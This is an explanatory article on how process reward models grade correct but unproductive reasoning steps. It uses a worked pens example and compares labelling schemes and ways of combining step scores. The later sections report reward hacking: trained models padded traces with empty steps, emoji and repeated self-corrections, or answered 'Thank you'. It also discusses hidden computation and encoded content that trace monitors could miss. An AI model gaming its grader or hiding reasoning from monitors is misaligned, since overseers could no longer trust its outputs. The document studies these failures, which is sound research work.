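# How to grade reasoning steps that are harmless but do no work

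## What is a reasoning step that does no work?

Process supervision is a method of training and checking AI models in which a grader scores each step of a model's written reasoning, not only the final answer. Researchers developed it largely on mathematics problems, where one wrong line can ruin a long solution. Many steps are correct and harmless but bring the model no closer to the answer. For example, a model calculating a price may restate the question, remark that a number is even, or check a result that was already right. Whether a grader should accept such steps depends on what "do no work" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

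A large language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and the model runs another pass of computation over the text so far to produce each one. Current models usually answer a hard question only after writing out a long stretch of working, called the reasoning trace or, in many papers, the chain of thought. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the text into query, trace and answer. Graders then cut the trace into steps, often at sentence ends or blank lines, but where they cut is a convention. For example, "12 / 3 = 4, and 4 is even" contains a useful calculation and a useless remark, and a grader sees the remark as a separate step only if the cut falls between them.

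Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer only. It is easy to apply wherever a program can check answers, but it misses bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. Process supervision gives feedback on every step. Human graders are expensive, so developers usually train a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one on about 800,000 human labels, including a neutral label for acceptable steps that made no progress. After each step, their PRM estimated the probability that the step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score.

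### What people do with a step grade

According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PRMs have since become central to getting more out of models when they answer questions and to working out which steps deserve credit. One common use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. With N at 1,860, the PRM that Lightman and colleagues built picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. A reward model trained only on final answers did so for 72.4%, and a majority vote among the answers was correct for 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison on matched data. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on these scores, so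 it could not adapt to the grader.

That changes when the grade feeds reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to write whatever earned a high reward. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not, while a process reward is a sum of step scores, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T for a trace of T steps. One of the rewards in *ScalePRM* (2025) instead includes the share of steps that the grader judged correct. With either a sum or a share, training pushes the model toward steps that score well with a grader that is itself only a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models (PRMs) can be biased and open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward with text that is not good.

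The remaining use is live monitoring. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that grades each step as it appears and halts the model at the first bad one. It let about 98% of valid reasoning run without interruption. Monitors can also check for intent to misbehave, rather than faulty reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended more research into reading traces for this purpose, while conceding that some misbehaviour would slip past. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, its reasoning trace or both. How much such a reviewer can catch depends on the system's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's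 actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### Twelve pens

Pens cost £2 for 3. What do 12 cost? Suppose that a model writes the six steps below and answers £8, which is right.

| Step | Does the answer depend on it logically? | Does it tell a reader anything new? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "3 pens cost £2, and I need the price of 12." | No | No, unless the model misread the question |
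| 2. "12 / 3 = 4, so there are 4 groups." | Yes | Yes |
| 3. "4 is even." | No | Nothing that helps |
| 4. "4 × 2 = 8, so 12 pens cost £8." | Yes | Yes |
| 5. "Check: 8 / 2 = 4 groups, and 4 × 3 = 12 pens." | No | Some reassurance |
| 6. "Let me be careful." | No | No |

In the plainest sense, the logical one, a step does no work if the answer still follows from the remaining steps without it. Only steps 2 and 4 are necessary by this test. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish a step's validity, meaning that it contains no error, from its utility, meaning that it contributes to a correct answer. All six steps are valid, so a grader that looks only for errors passes them all, even though four have no utility.

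A step can also fail by telling its reader nothing new. Here the answer depends on the reader, and a measure in the same survey, conditional V-information, makes the dependence exact. Take one model that predicts the answer from the question alone, and another that also sees the step. The step's value is

log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

where g is the probability that the model with the step gives to answer a, g′ is the probability from the model without it, q is the question and t is the step. If a weak reader put 50% on £8 before seeing step 2 and 80% afterwards, the step is worth log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47 in natural logarithms. A strong reader who starts at 99% has about 0.01 left to gain from anything the model could write. Step 1 usually scores nothing with either of them. But had the model taken the price to be £2 per pen, step 1 is where a person would have noticed, so a restatement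 that is idle in the logic can still be worth having for a human overseer.

Anyone can tell from the text whether a step does no work in either of those two senses. The other two senses concern what happens inside the model, and the text is poor evidence of that.

A step has no causal effect if changing it doesn't change the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. They ran the test with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the size of the two effects. They called a step decorative if the average was 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.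 Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. That may be because calculations are the most common kind of step, but it still goes against the natural assumption that calculations affect the answer and only the surrounding talk is unnecessary. If a model can get from the question to £8 without writing anything, it may well answer £8 even if step 2 is changed.

Step 6 could turn out the other way round. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its trace 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers, using only those replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty shifted the answers more than calculations did. The main analysis covers only 20 traces by one mid-sized model on ten hard problems, though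 an appendix applies the same methods to other reasoning models. Still, the result fits with how such sentences function. "Let me be careful" proves nothing, but it could change how the model approaches the problem if it comes near the start of a trace, whereas it can change little if it comes last, after the model has written £8.

Whether a step appears to do work also depends on the test. When Bogdan and colleagues instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A planning sentence doesn't help under that test because the model can't carry out the plan before answering. Removing a single sentence can also make a useful step look as if it does no work. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that the content of a removed sentence often reappears later in the trace. For example, if "12 / 3 = 4" is deleted, the model may write it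 again two lines later.

The computational sense concerns the tokens rather than their meaning. A model runs another pass of computation for each token, and later passes can use the internal results of earlier ones. So a model could in principle make progress on the problem while writing "4 is even". There is some evidence for this. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised one open-weight model's score on an addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%. The wording of the six steps doesn't show whether a model used any of them in this way.

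The causal and computational senses are easy to confuse. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nine models' internal states to estimate when each had reached its answer, and compared that with when the answer appeared in the text. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model kept producing text that looked like deliberation after the internal signal had settled. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. But the replacement text still gives the model tokens to compute over, so the result is mainly evidence about the wording. A companion test that cut traces short pointed the same way. Even so, Li and colleagues do not claim that these steps play no computational role, because their probe could have missed one.

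An unproductive step is a correct and harmless step whose text brings the solution no closer. Steps 1, 3, 5 and 6 are examples. The definition covers only the text, which is what a grader sees. It leaves open whether the step changed the answer or gave the model room to compute.

### The check

Step 5 is harder to classify than the others in the group. It is unproductive in the trace above because the answer was £8 both before and after the check. But if the model had mistakenly written 4 × 2 = 6 at step 4, the backwards check would have given 6 / 2 = 3 groups and 3 × 3 = 9 pens instead of 12, exposing the error.

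A self-check that exposes an error only helps if the model acts on it. Zhao and colleagues show two examples in which they changed numbers earlier in a trace and left a correct self-check in place. In one, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in the other, the check had no influence and the model gave the wrong answer.

So a check is valuable mostly as part of a habit of checking. Suppose a model slips in 2% of such problems and, when it writes a check, repairs half of its slips. Checking every time raises its accuracy by one percentage point, provided that the checks never spoil a right answer. Yet in 98 traces out of 100 there is no slip to find, and a grader that looks at each of those traces separately will find an unproductive step. This defence does not cover endless repetition. Wang and colleagues describe a word problem about clip sales in which the model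 works out that half of 48 is 24, confirms it, and then keeps confirming it without end. They reasonably class that as a fault, since repeating the same sum will rarely catch what the first check missed.

### Three worries

The padding worry is that a model under training will write unproductive text because it raises the model's grade. The hidden-computation worry is that a model will do the reasoning behind its answer while writing something bland, so an overseer who reads every step will still miss that reasoning. The encoded-content worry is that harmless-looking text will carry information that a model can use but a human reader cannot see.

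Padding, hidden computation and encoded content call for different evidence. A grader can look for padding in the text, because padding adds nothing to the argument, whatever else it does. Hidden computation leaves no such sign, and the opportunity for it seems to be growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models to better performance without any written reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. If a step contains encoded content, its exact wording would matter to the model, so a paraphrase that seems equivalent to a human reader could change the answer.

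## How do existing schemes label correct steps that make no progress?

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a separate label, neutral, for correct steps that make no progress. Labellers for their dataset, PRM800K, read about 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, written by a model built on GPT-4, and marked the steps positive, neutral or negative. According to the paper's appendix, a neutral step is reasonable, correct and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including some correct steps, because labellers were instructed to reject any claim they needed pencil and paper to confirm.

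By these definitions, steps 2 and 4 of the pens trace are positive. Steps 1, 3 and 6 are neutral, though a strict labeller might reject "4 is even" as a non sequitur. Step 5, a check, is probably neutral too. Labellers could mark it positive if it pointed out an earlier mistake, but there isn't one.

### Two meanings of neutral

The main text of the same paper instead describes the neutral label as a sign of ambiguity, which can apply to a step that is "subtly misleading" or to a poor suggestion that is technically valid. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which requires neutral steps to be reasonable.

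The labellers' instructions give examples of two kinds of neutral step, idle and slightly risky. Restating an earlier step is neutral, and so is encouragement ("Great job!") or a complaint that the problem is hard. The instructions also discuss a solution to x² + x = 0 that divides by x, on the condition that x is not 0, to get x + 1 = 0. Labellers could call this step positive, because it is true, or neutral, because it leaves the reader unsure what happens when x is 0. The solution's final answer, x = −1, is incomplete because it omits x = 0. The neutral labels used to train a grader therefore mix idle remarks with slightly risky steps.

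Whether a step makes progress also depends on what came before it. In another example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000. Working out 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on deserves positive labels at first, because the last digits follow a pattern. Under the instructions, labellers should switch to neutral at a point they choose between 2^6 and 2^10, since by then the model could have noticed the pattern and is stalling. A sensible attempt that turns out to be in the wrong direction could still earn a positive label, because the researchers wanted models to learn how to recover from failed attempts.

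Plans are especially awkward to label. One sample record published with the data concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its first step restates the goal and is labeled neutral, as expected. The second step is also labeled neutral, although it proposes the right method, factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors. That seems harsh, since under the instructions, setting a direction is a reason for a positive label. It also fits poorly with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that planning sentences shift a model's answers more than calculations do.

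It is hard to say how often this happened. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. But the test was about which steps were incorrect, and there was less scrutiny of how labellers distinguished neutral steps from positive ones.

### Solutions that got stuck

In the first phase of data collection, labellers saw several candidates for each next step. If all were bad, a labeller could write a better one. Otherwise the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions then got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences of neutral steps", which were reasonable but made almost no progress.

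The sample record shows how this could happen. Two of the five candidates for its third step were wrong. The other three, which stated a basic fact about factorials or a plan to use a factor tree, were neutral. Under the phase 1 rule, the solution would have continued from one of the neutral steps.

In phase 2, which produced about 95% of the labels, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, so they could no longer run on indefinitely, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. These changes saved the labellers time but didn't settle how to grade a neutral step.

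Phase 1 shows that a capable model can keep producing acceptable steps without making progress, even under a rule to choose a positive step whenever one is available. It is not evidence of padding, because the model was not rewarded for its neutral steps.

### Does it matter how neutral steps count?

Lightman and colleagues put off the decision until they had a trained PRM. It gives each step a probability for each of the three labels, so a step's score can be the probability of positive plus neutral, or of positive alone. Suppose the PRM gives "4 is even" a 10% chance of being positive, 88% neutral and 2% negative. The step scores 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.10 if it counts as negative. The solution's score is then either the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. The four combinations gave these results when the PRM picked the best of 1,860 solutions:

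| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The test had 500 problems, so the largest gap in the table is four problems. Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor and used the top-left combination for their other results.

The gap should be small when selecting from 1,860 candidates, because there will often be a correct solution with few idle remarks, so a rule that penalizes those remarks can still find a right answer. The test also counts only final answers, so a rambling correct solution scores the same as a concise one.

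We cannot learn much about training from this, because the model that wrote the solutions never trained on these scores, so they could not affect how often it restated things. If the same scores became rewards, scoring "4 is even" at 0.98 rather than 0.10 could lead a model to write in a quite different style. The size of the difference would also depend on whether training multiplies the step scores, adds them or takes the lowest.

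Not all later work keeps the neutral label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, still presents +1, 0 and −1 as the labels for a PRM. But Lightman and colleagues had already dropped the neutral label in their smaller experiments, where the large PRM graded steps to train smaller models. They counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and as correct otherwise. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines a step as correct or incorrect, and describes the usual training data as solutions with the first error marked. All six steps in the pens example count as correct under either of these two-label schemes.

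### Scoring validity and redundancy separately

A grader can avoid deciding whether neutral is good or bad by reporting two numbers. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, did this with ReasonEval, a family of graders that they trained on PRM800K. For each step, ReasonEval estimates the probabilities of the three labels and combines them as follows:

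validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

With the probabilities above, "4 is even" has a validity of 0.98 and a redundancy of 0.88. A solution's validity is the lowest among its steps and its redundancy is the highest, so one redundant step makes the whole solution redundant. Xia and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy. The pens trace would very likely be labelled both valid and redundant, which describes it accurately.

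ReasonEval is less accurate at detecting redundant steps than incorrect ones. One measure of accuracy is how often a grader ranks a randomly chosen faulty step above a randomly chosen sound one, where guessing would give 50%. The best version of ReasonEval on each test scored 92.8% for incorrect steps but only 72.2% for redundant ones. Xia and colleagues attribute the lower score to the ambiguity of redundancy. The redundancy test used solutions from PRM800K itself, so inconsistent human labels may account for part of the shortfall.

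Counting neutral steps as valid helped ReasonEval find errors. Every version did worse when validity was p(positive) alone, and the weakest fell from 80.0% to 67.1% on individual steps. A grader that penalizes neutral steps is partly measuring something other than mistakes.

Xia and colleagues then used ReasonEval on models specialised in mathematics. One family, Abel, had high redundancy because its solutions often began by restating the problem. Redundancy was also higher in solutions with wrong answers, which they interpret as a sign that uncertain models make more unproductive attempts. They also used redundancy to filter 10,000 training examples. A model trained on the 71.9% that passed scored 21.8% on MATH, compared with 20.3% for models trained on random subsets of the same size and 22.2% for one trained on the full set. Its solutions averaged 682 tokens, compared with 746 for the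 random-subset models.

### Labels from rollouts

Many developers get step labels from rollouts instead of from people. A model writes several continuations from the end of each step, and a program counts how many reach the correct answer. One common rule marks the step correct if any continuation succeeds, and another scores the step by the share that succeed. Math-Shepherd, a dataset of about 440,000 solutions labelled this way, has only two labels, correct and incorrect.

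The numbers below are invented to show how the methods differ. Suppose a model gets the pens question right in 80% of attempts when it starts from the question alone.

| Step | Likely human label | Any continuation succeeds? | Share that succeed | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | Neutral | Yes | 80% | 0 |
| 2. "12 / 3 = 4" | Positive | Yes | 95% | +15 points |
| 3. "4 is even" | Neutral | Yes | 95% | 0 |
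| 4. "4 × 2 = 8" | Positive | Yes | 100% | +5 points |
| 5. Checks the answer | Neutral | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| 6. "Let me be careful" | Neutral | Yes | 100% | 0 |

The any-success rule labels all six steps correct. Scoring by share is stranger, because "Let me be careful" gets 100% and the division that made most of the progress gets 95%. The share measures how good a position the solution has reached, so a step that leaves the position unchanged gets the credit that earlier steps earned. That fits a test by Xia and colleagues, in which a grader trained on Math-Shepherd scored 53.0% at spotting redundant steps, barely better than guessing.

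An unproductive step can also get a bad label because of an earlier mistake. If the model had written 4 × 2 = 6 and then "6 is even", the remark would be true, but few continuations from it would end at £8. The mistake might get a good label if the model tended to notice and repair it later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies both high rewards for wrong steps that the model later corrects and low rewards for correct steps that precede a failure.

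The last column of the table shows a progress reward, which is the change a step makes in the estimated chance of a correct answer. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses this reward because a share of successes is never negative and so cannot penalise an ineffective step. The four unproductive steps receive no credit, but neither do many useful steps, since a model may need several of them before its chances improve. The method therefore passes a discounted part of a later change back to the steps shortly before it. The step "4 is even" could receive some of the credit for the final multiplication because it comes immediately before it.

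Sampling error could also easily make a harmless remark appear to help or hurt. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 80%, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead uses the probability that the model itself assigns to the correct answer. A step earns a reward only if it raises that probability above its level after every earlier step, so a model gains nothing by lowering the probability and then restoring it. Steps that add no information get zero, and the method uses these scores to divide a length penalty among the steps.

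Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, argue that a harmless restatement should get less credit than a decisive step, even when both appear in a trace that ends correctly. They train a small model to predict from a whole trace whether its answer is right, then divide the prediction among the steps with a relative of the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a payoff according to each participant's contribution. But before training the PRM, they convert every positive credit to a label of 1 and every negative credit to a label of 0. A restatement with a credit of 0.001 gets the same label as a decisive step with a credit of 0.4, if the restatement passes a consistency check. Steps with a credit of exactly zero are the only ones that are always dropped from this part of the training. Over many examples, restatements might still get middling scores if their credits are positive about as often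 as negative.

### Charging for redundancy

Other recent schemes make redundant steps costly. In the second stage of the training method by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, a language model judges each step to be useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward for a correct answer is

The score multiplies the share of steps that are useful by the penalties for the other four labels and by a factor that falls slowly as the number of steps grows.

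If the judge finds two useful steps and four redundant ones in the pens trace, the first factor is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the penalty weight for redundant steps were 0.2, the second would be 1 − 0.2 × 4/6, or about 0.87. So the redundant steps lower the score mainly by reducing the share of useful steps, and the explicit penalty lowers it only slightly further.

Liu and colleagues added this stage to an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on one set of problems. Average length fell from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, and accuracy barely changed, from 65.86% to 66.35%. The share of useful steps rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, but this is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it looks, because the separate judge that measured it used the same five labels as the reward.

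Some schemes find redundant steps without using a language model as a judge. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalises repetition. This could catch a model that keeps confirming the same sum, but it would miss the restatement in step 1, which has no earlier sentence to repeat, and probably "4 is even" as well. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the attention from the final solution to a step is unusually low, the method reduces that step's share of the credit for a correct answer.

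These three methods apply step-level penalties only when the final answer is right. Liu and colleagues explain that rewarding brevity in wrong answers could teach a model to give wrong answers quickly. But this means that in failed attempts, where Xia and colleagues found more redundancy, the methods don't distinguish useful steps from those that make no progress.

Some schemes instead deduct points for departures from a reference solution. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) scores traces out of 10 and deducts up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference number. If the reference has five steps, a trace loses about 1 point for one extra step, 2.4 for two, and the full 3 for three or more. The pens trace, with six steps where two would do, also loses 3. The deduction depends only on the number of steps, so a trace loses as much for splitting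 a useful calculation into several steps as for adding idle remarks.

Their other graders would treat the same trace differently. Human annotators could deduct at most 1 point for redundancy. Another judge, a language model without access to the reference steps, checks whether each step is correct, necessary and consistent, but gives only a single score of 0 or 1. If that judge failed steps for being unnecessary, "4 is even" would get the same 0 as a false calculation.

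A reference can also be a stronger model's trace. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, sort steps into 20 kinds of activity, such as recalling a definition or checking validity, and align them with a teacher model's activities. By default, each activity that the teacher did not perform adds a penalty of one unit. The check in the pens trace is therefore penalized unless the teacher also checked.

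*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the scheme that most favors checks. Each problem has a list of criteria, and a judge ties each criterion to a particular step. A step that meets no criterion earns nothing from the list, though it still shares in the reward for a correct final answer. Standard good steps split a total of 0.8, while optional extras such as cross-checking split 1.0. If the pens problem had two standard criteria and one bonus for checking, steps 2 and 4 would earn 0.4 each and the check would earn 1.0. The method then compares each step's reward with rewards at the same position in the model's other attempts, so the final reward for a check that appears every time would be small.

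Xie and colleagues designed the method partly because an earlier one, which gave a single score to the whole response, seemed to encourage endless self-correction. On a set of competition problems, 48.1% of responses looped under the earlier method and 26.5% under theirs. The loop rate alone is a poor measure of the rewards' effect, since the original model looped in 56.8% of responses before either kind of training. The average number of self-correction phrases per response is a better measure. It rose from 0.9 in the original model to 25.4 after training on whole-response scores and 14.8 after training on step-by-step scores.

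## When does accepting such steps reward padding?

Accepting harmless steps rewards padding only when one more accepted step raises the grade of the whole trace. That depends on how the training method combines the step scores.

### The pens trace under four rules

As a hypothetical example, suppose a PRM scores the two working steps of the pens trace at 0.95 and 0.90, and each of the four unproductive steps at 0.99 because statements like "4 is even" are plainly correct. The last column of the table shows the results if neutral steps count as negative and each unproductive step scores 0.05 instead.

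| Rule | Steps 2 and 4 only | All six steps, unproductive ones at 0.99 | All six steps, unproductive ones at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.85 | 5.81 | 2.05 |
| Mean | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.342 |
| Product | 0.855 | 0.821 | 0.000005 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

When step scores are summed, the four unproductive steps triple the grade, and another hundred would add 99 points. Treating neutral as negative doesn't fix this, because each unproductive step still scores 0.05 and the four together raise the sum from 1.85 to 2.05. A sum discourages padding only if unproductive steps score below zero.

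The mean rises whenever a new step scores above the current average. The mean can't go above 0.99 here, so the gain from padding soon runs out. But padding can also hide a mistake. If step 4 were wrong and scored 0.10, the two working steps would average 0.525, and the four unproductive steps would raise that to 0.835. A reward for the share of correct steps, like the one in *ScalePRM*, has the same weakness.

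When the grade is the product of the step scores, each unproductive step lowers it by about 1%. This discourages padding, but it also penalizes length of any kind. A solution to a hard problem that needs a hundred careful steps, each scored 0.99, gets a grade of only 0.37.

Padding doesn't change the minimum when neutral steps count as positive, so it is neither rewarded nor penalized. But if neutral steps count as negative, one accurate recap scored 0.05 would put a correct solution below a trace whose worst step was a wild guess scored 0.3. The same recap would also lower the product from 0.855 to 0.043.

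The choice of rule barely mattered when Lightman and colleagues picked among finished solutions, but it matters far more in reinforcement learning. None of these rules deals with padding inside a step. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that PRMs gave higher scores to wordier versions of steps with the same meaning, so wordiness could raise even the minimum step score.

### What happened with sums

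Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried rewarding the sum of step scores on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One version earned a reward only for correct final answers, while another also earned the PRM's score for every step. The PRM had learned from rollout labels under the any-success rule.

Training on final answers alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. The model's solutions grew much longer and filled up with short steps that contributed nothing, eventually including single words and emoji. In one published example, about the tenth term of a number sequence, the step scores totaled 146.42. "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, "Find known numbers" scored 0.97, and, much later, a step containing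 only the word "nothing" scored 0.13.

The PRM gave the worst of this text low scores, but even 0.13 was more reward than the model would have got by stopping, as with the 0.05 steps in the table. The weights made this worse. In the paper's training settings, a correct answer was worth 5 points and a step could be worth nearly 1, so six steps at 0.99 were worth more than a correct answer. Normalising the step scores, a common adjustment, only delayed the damage, and accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

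In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a different failure of the sum. They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger mathematics model. In reinforcement learning, each update adjusts the model based on a graded batch of its attempts. Under the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. A run that also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

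This model learned to think about the problem without ever solving it. Its solutions tended to open with remarks about how to proceed, which the PRM scored highly, followed by calculations, which could be wrong and lose points. Summing the scores made the opening remarks more likely and the flawed calculations less likely. Each remark may have been sensible, but a model can add any number of them without risking an error.

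Two papers from 2026 report similar behaviour on other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model was trained to critique answers and rewarded for matching human critiques. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. An earlier version of the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, which led the model to write an excessive number of critiques. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that reliably earn it. To discourage this, the paper deducts 0.3 from a trace that loops without reaching the right answer.

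*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that when length itself was rewarded, some traces filled with blank lines or identical steps. Training could then collapse permanently, because a model that writes this way already earns the highest length reward. The paper's remedy was to introduce the length reward gradually. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also lists meaningless repetition and extraneous reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking. These reports are good evidence that padding recurs, but most are practical notes without counts, so they give little indication of how often.

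In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, small models answered questions about a passage, and a PRM gave each sentence of the trace +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added no information. The method therefore penalises similarity to earlier sentences and, separately, repetition of the same strings of words. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the similarity penalty lowered the accuracy score from 62.3 to 61.1, whereas removing the penalty for literal repetition lowered it to 54.7, so outright looping apparently did more harm than rewording. The similarity penalty also starts small. Under its formula, a correct sentence scores 1, its first near-repeat scores 0.8, and only its fifth scores 0.

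### Capping the reward

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they call clip and delta. The clip rule replaces a step's score s with

min(s − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η at 0.9, all six steps of the pens trace get 0, while a dubious step with a score of 0.3 gets −0.6. No step can earn anything, so writing more of them can't help.

The delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets nothing from the PRM and the one before it keeps its full score. In the pens trace, the scores are 0.99, 0.95, 0.99, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, so the rewards are 0.04, −0.04, 0.09, −0.09, 0.99 and 0. They add up to 0.99, the score of the first step, so ten more remarks at the end would leave the total unchanged.

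This is not a progress reward, though it resembles one, because the PRM's scores here are judgements of whether the reasoning is correct so far, and the rule subtracts the next score rather than the previous one. Reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and those that come after it. For any step before the last, these rewards cancel in the same way and leave that step's own score. "4 is even" therefore gets credit of 0.99, and the division before it gets 0.95. The delta rule removes the reward for writing more steps but leaves a slight preference for safe ones.

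Both repairs prevented the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with clip, 30.7% with delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for training on final answers alone. Across six models, the combination beat training on final answers by at most 0.9 percentage points, and for one model it was 0.4 points worse. Once padding no longer raised the reward, the step scores had little effect on accuracy.

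Gao and colleagues also padded solutions by hand to see which rewards would rise. They added empty steps such as "Step done" to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. Solutions with empty or repeated steps got much higher totals under the plain sum, with or without a fixed penalty per step. The mean reward per step was higher for the padded solution once the last sentence had appeared enough times. Under the clip rule, the total fell as the repeats accumulated.

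A cap may also explain why one reward did not produce the expected padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward that paid 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. On 1,319 school-level word problems, the trained model wrote 6.1 lines on average. Correct answers came with more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%).

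That result would be unexpected if the model were adding empty lines to reach the threshold. The model also had little incentive to write more than three lines, since a fourth earns no extra reward. Still, the audit compares right and wrong answers from a single trained model, so it can't show whether the reward made the traces longer. According to the paper, subtler forms of hacking remain possible.

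### Grading by the worst step

Cheng and colleagues instead propose grading a trace by its minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the pens trace, step 4 has the worst score, 0.90, so steps 1 to 4 each get 0.90 and steps 5 and 6 get zero.

In practice, they approximate the minimum by giving each step a weight that grows as its score falls:

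r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i, and T is the temperature, set to 0.1 in their experiments. The sum of these weighted scores is close to the minimum when one step is much worse than the rest, and more like the mean when all the scores are similar. On the pens scores, the four unproductive steps raise the sum from 0.919 to 0.955, so padding can still raise the score slightly in traces without a clear error.

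The approximation worked far better than the sum. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the model averaged 49.3% across the five benchmarks with no reward for correct answers, compared with 48.3% when only correct answers were rewarded. These figures come from the best saved version of each model. The PRM-only run also failed later, at about update 270, when its accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues report that every PRM-only run eventually failed this way.

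The model had learned to answer questions with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scored each step without access to any later steps, and "Thank you" isn't wrong as a step. The pens scores have the same flaw. A trace consisting only of "Let me be careful" scores 0.99 by all three rules, while the correct solution scores 0.90 by the minimum, 0.925 by the mean and 0.855 by the product. These rules can stop extra steps from raising the score, but they don't require any step to help solve the problem.

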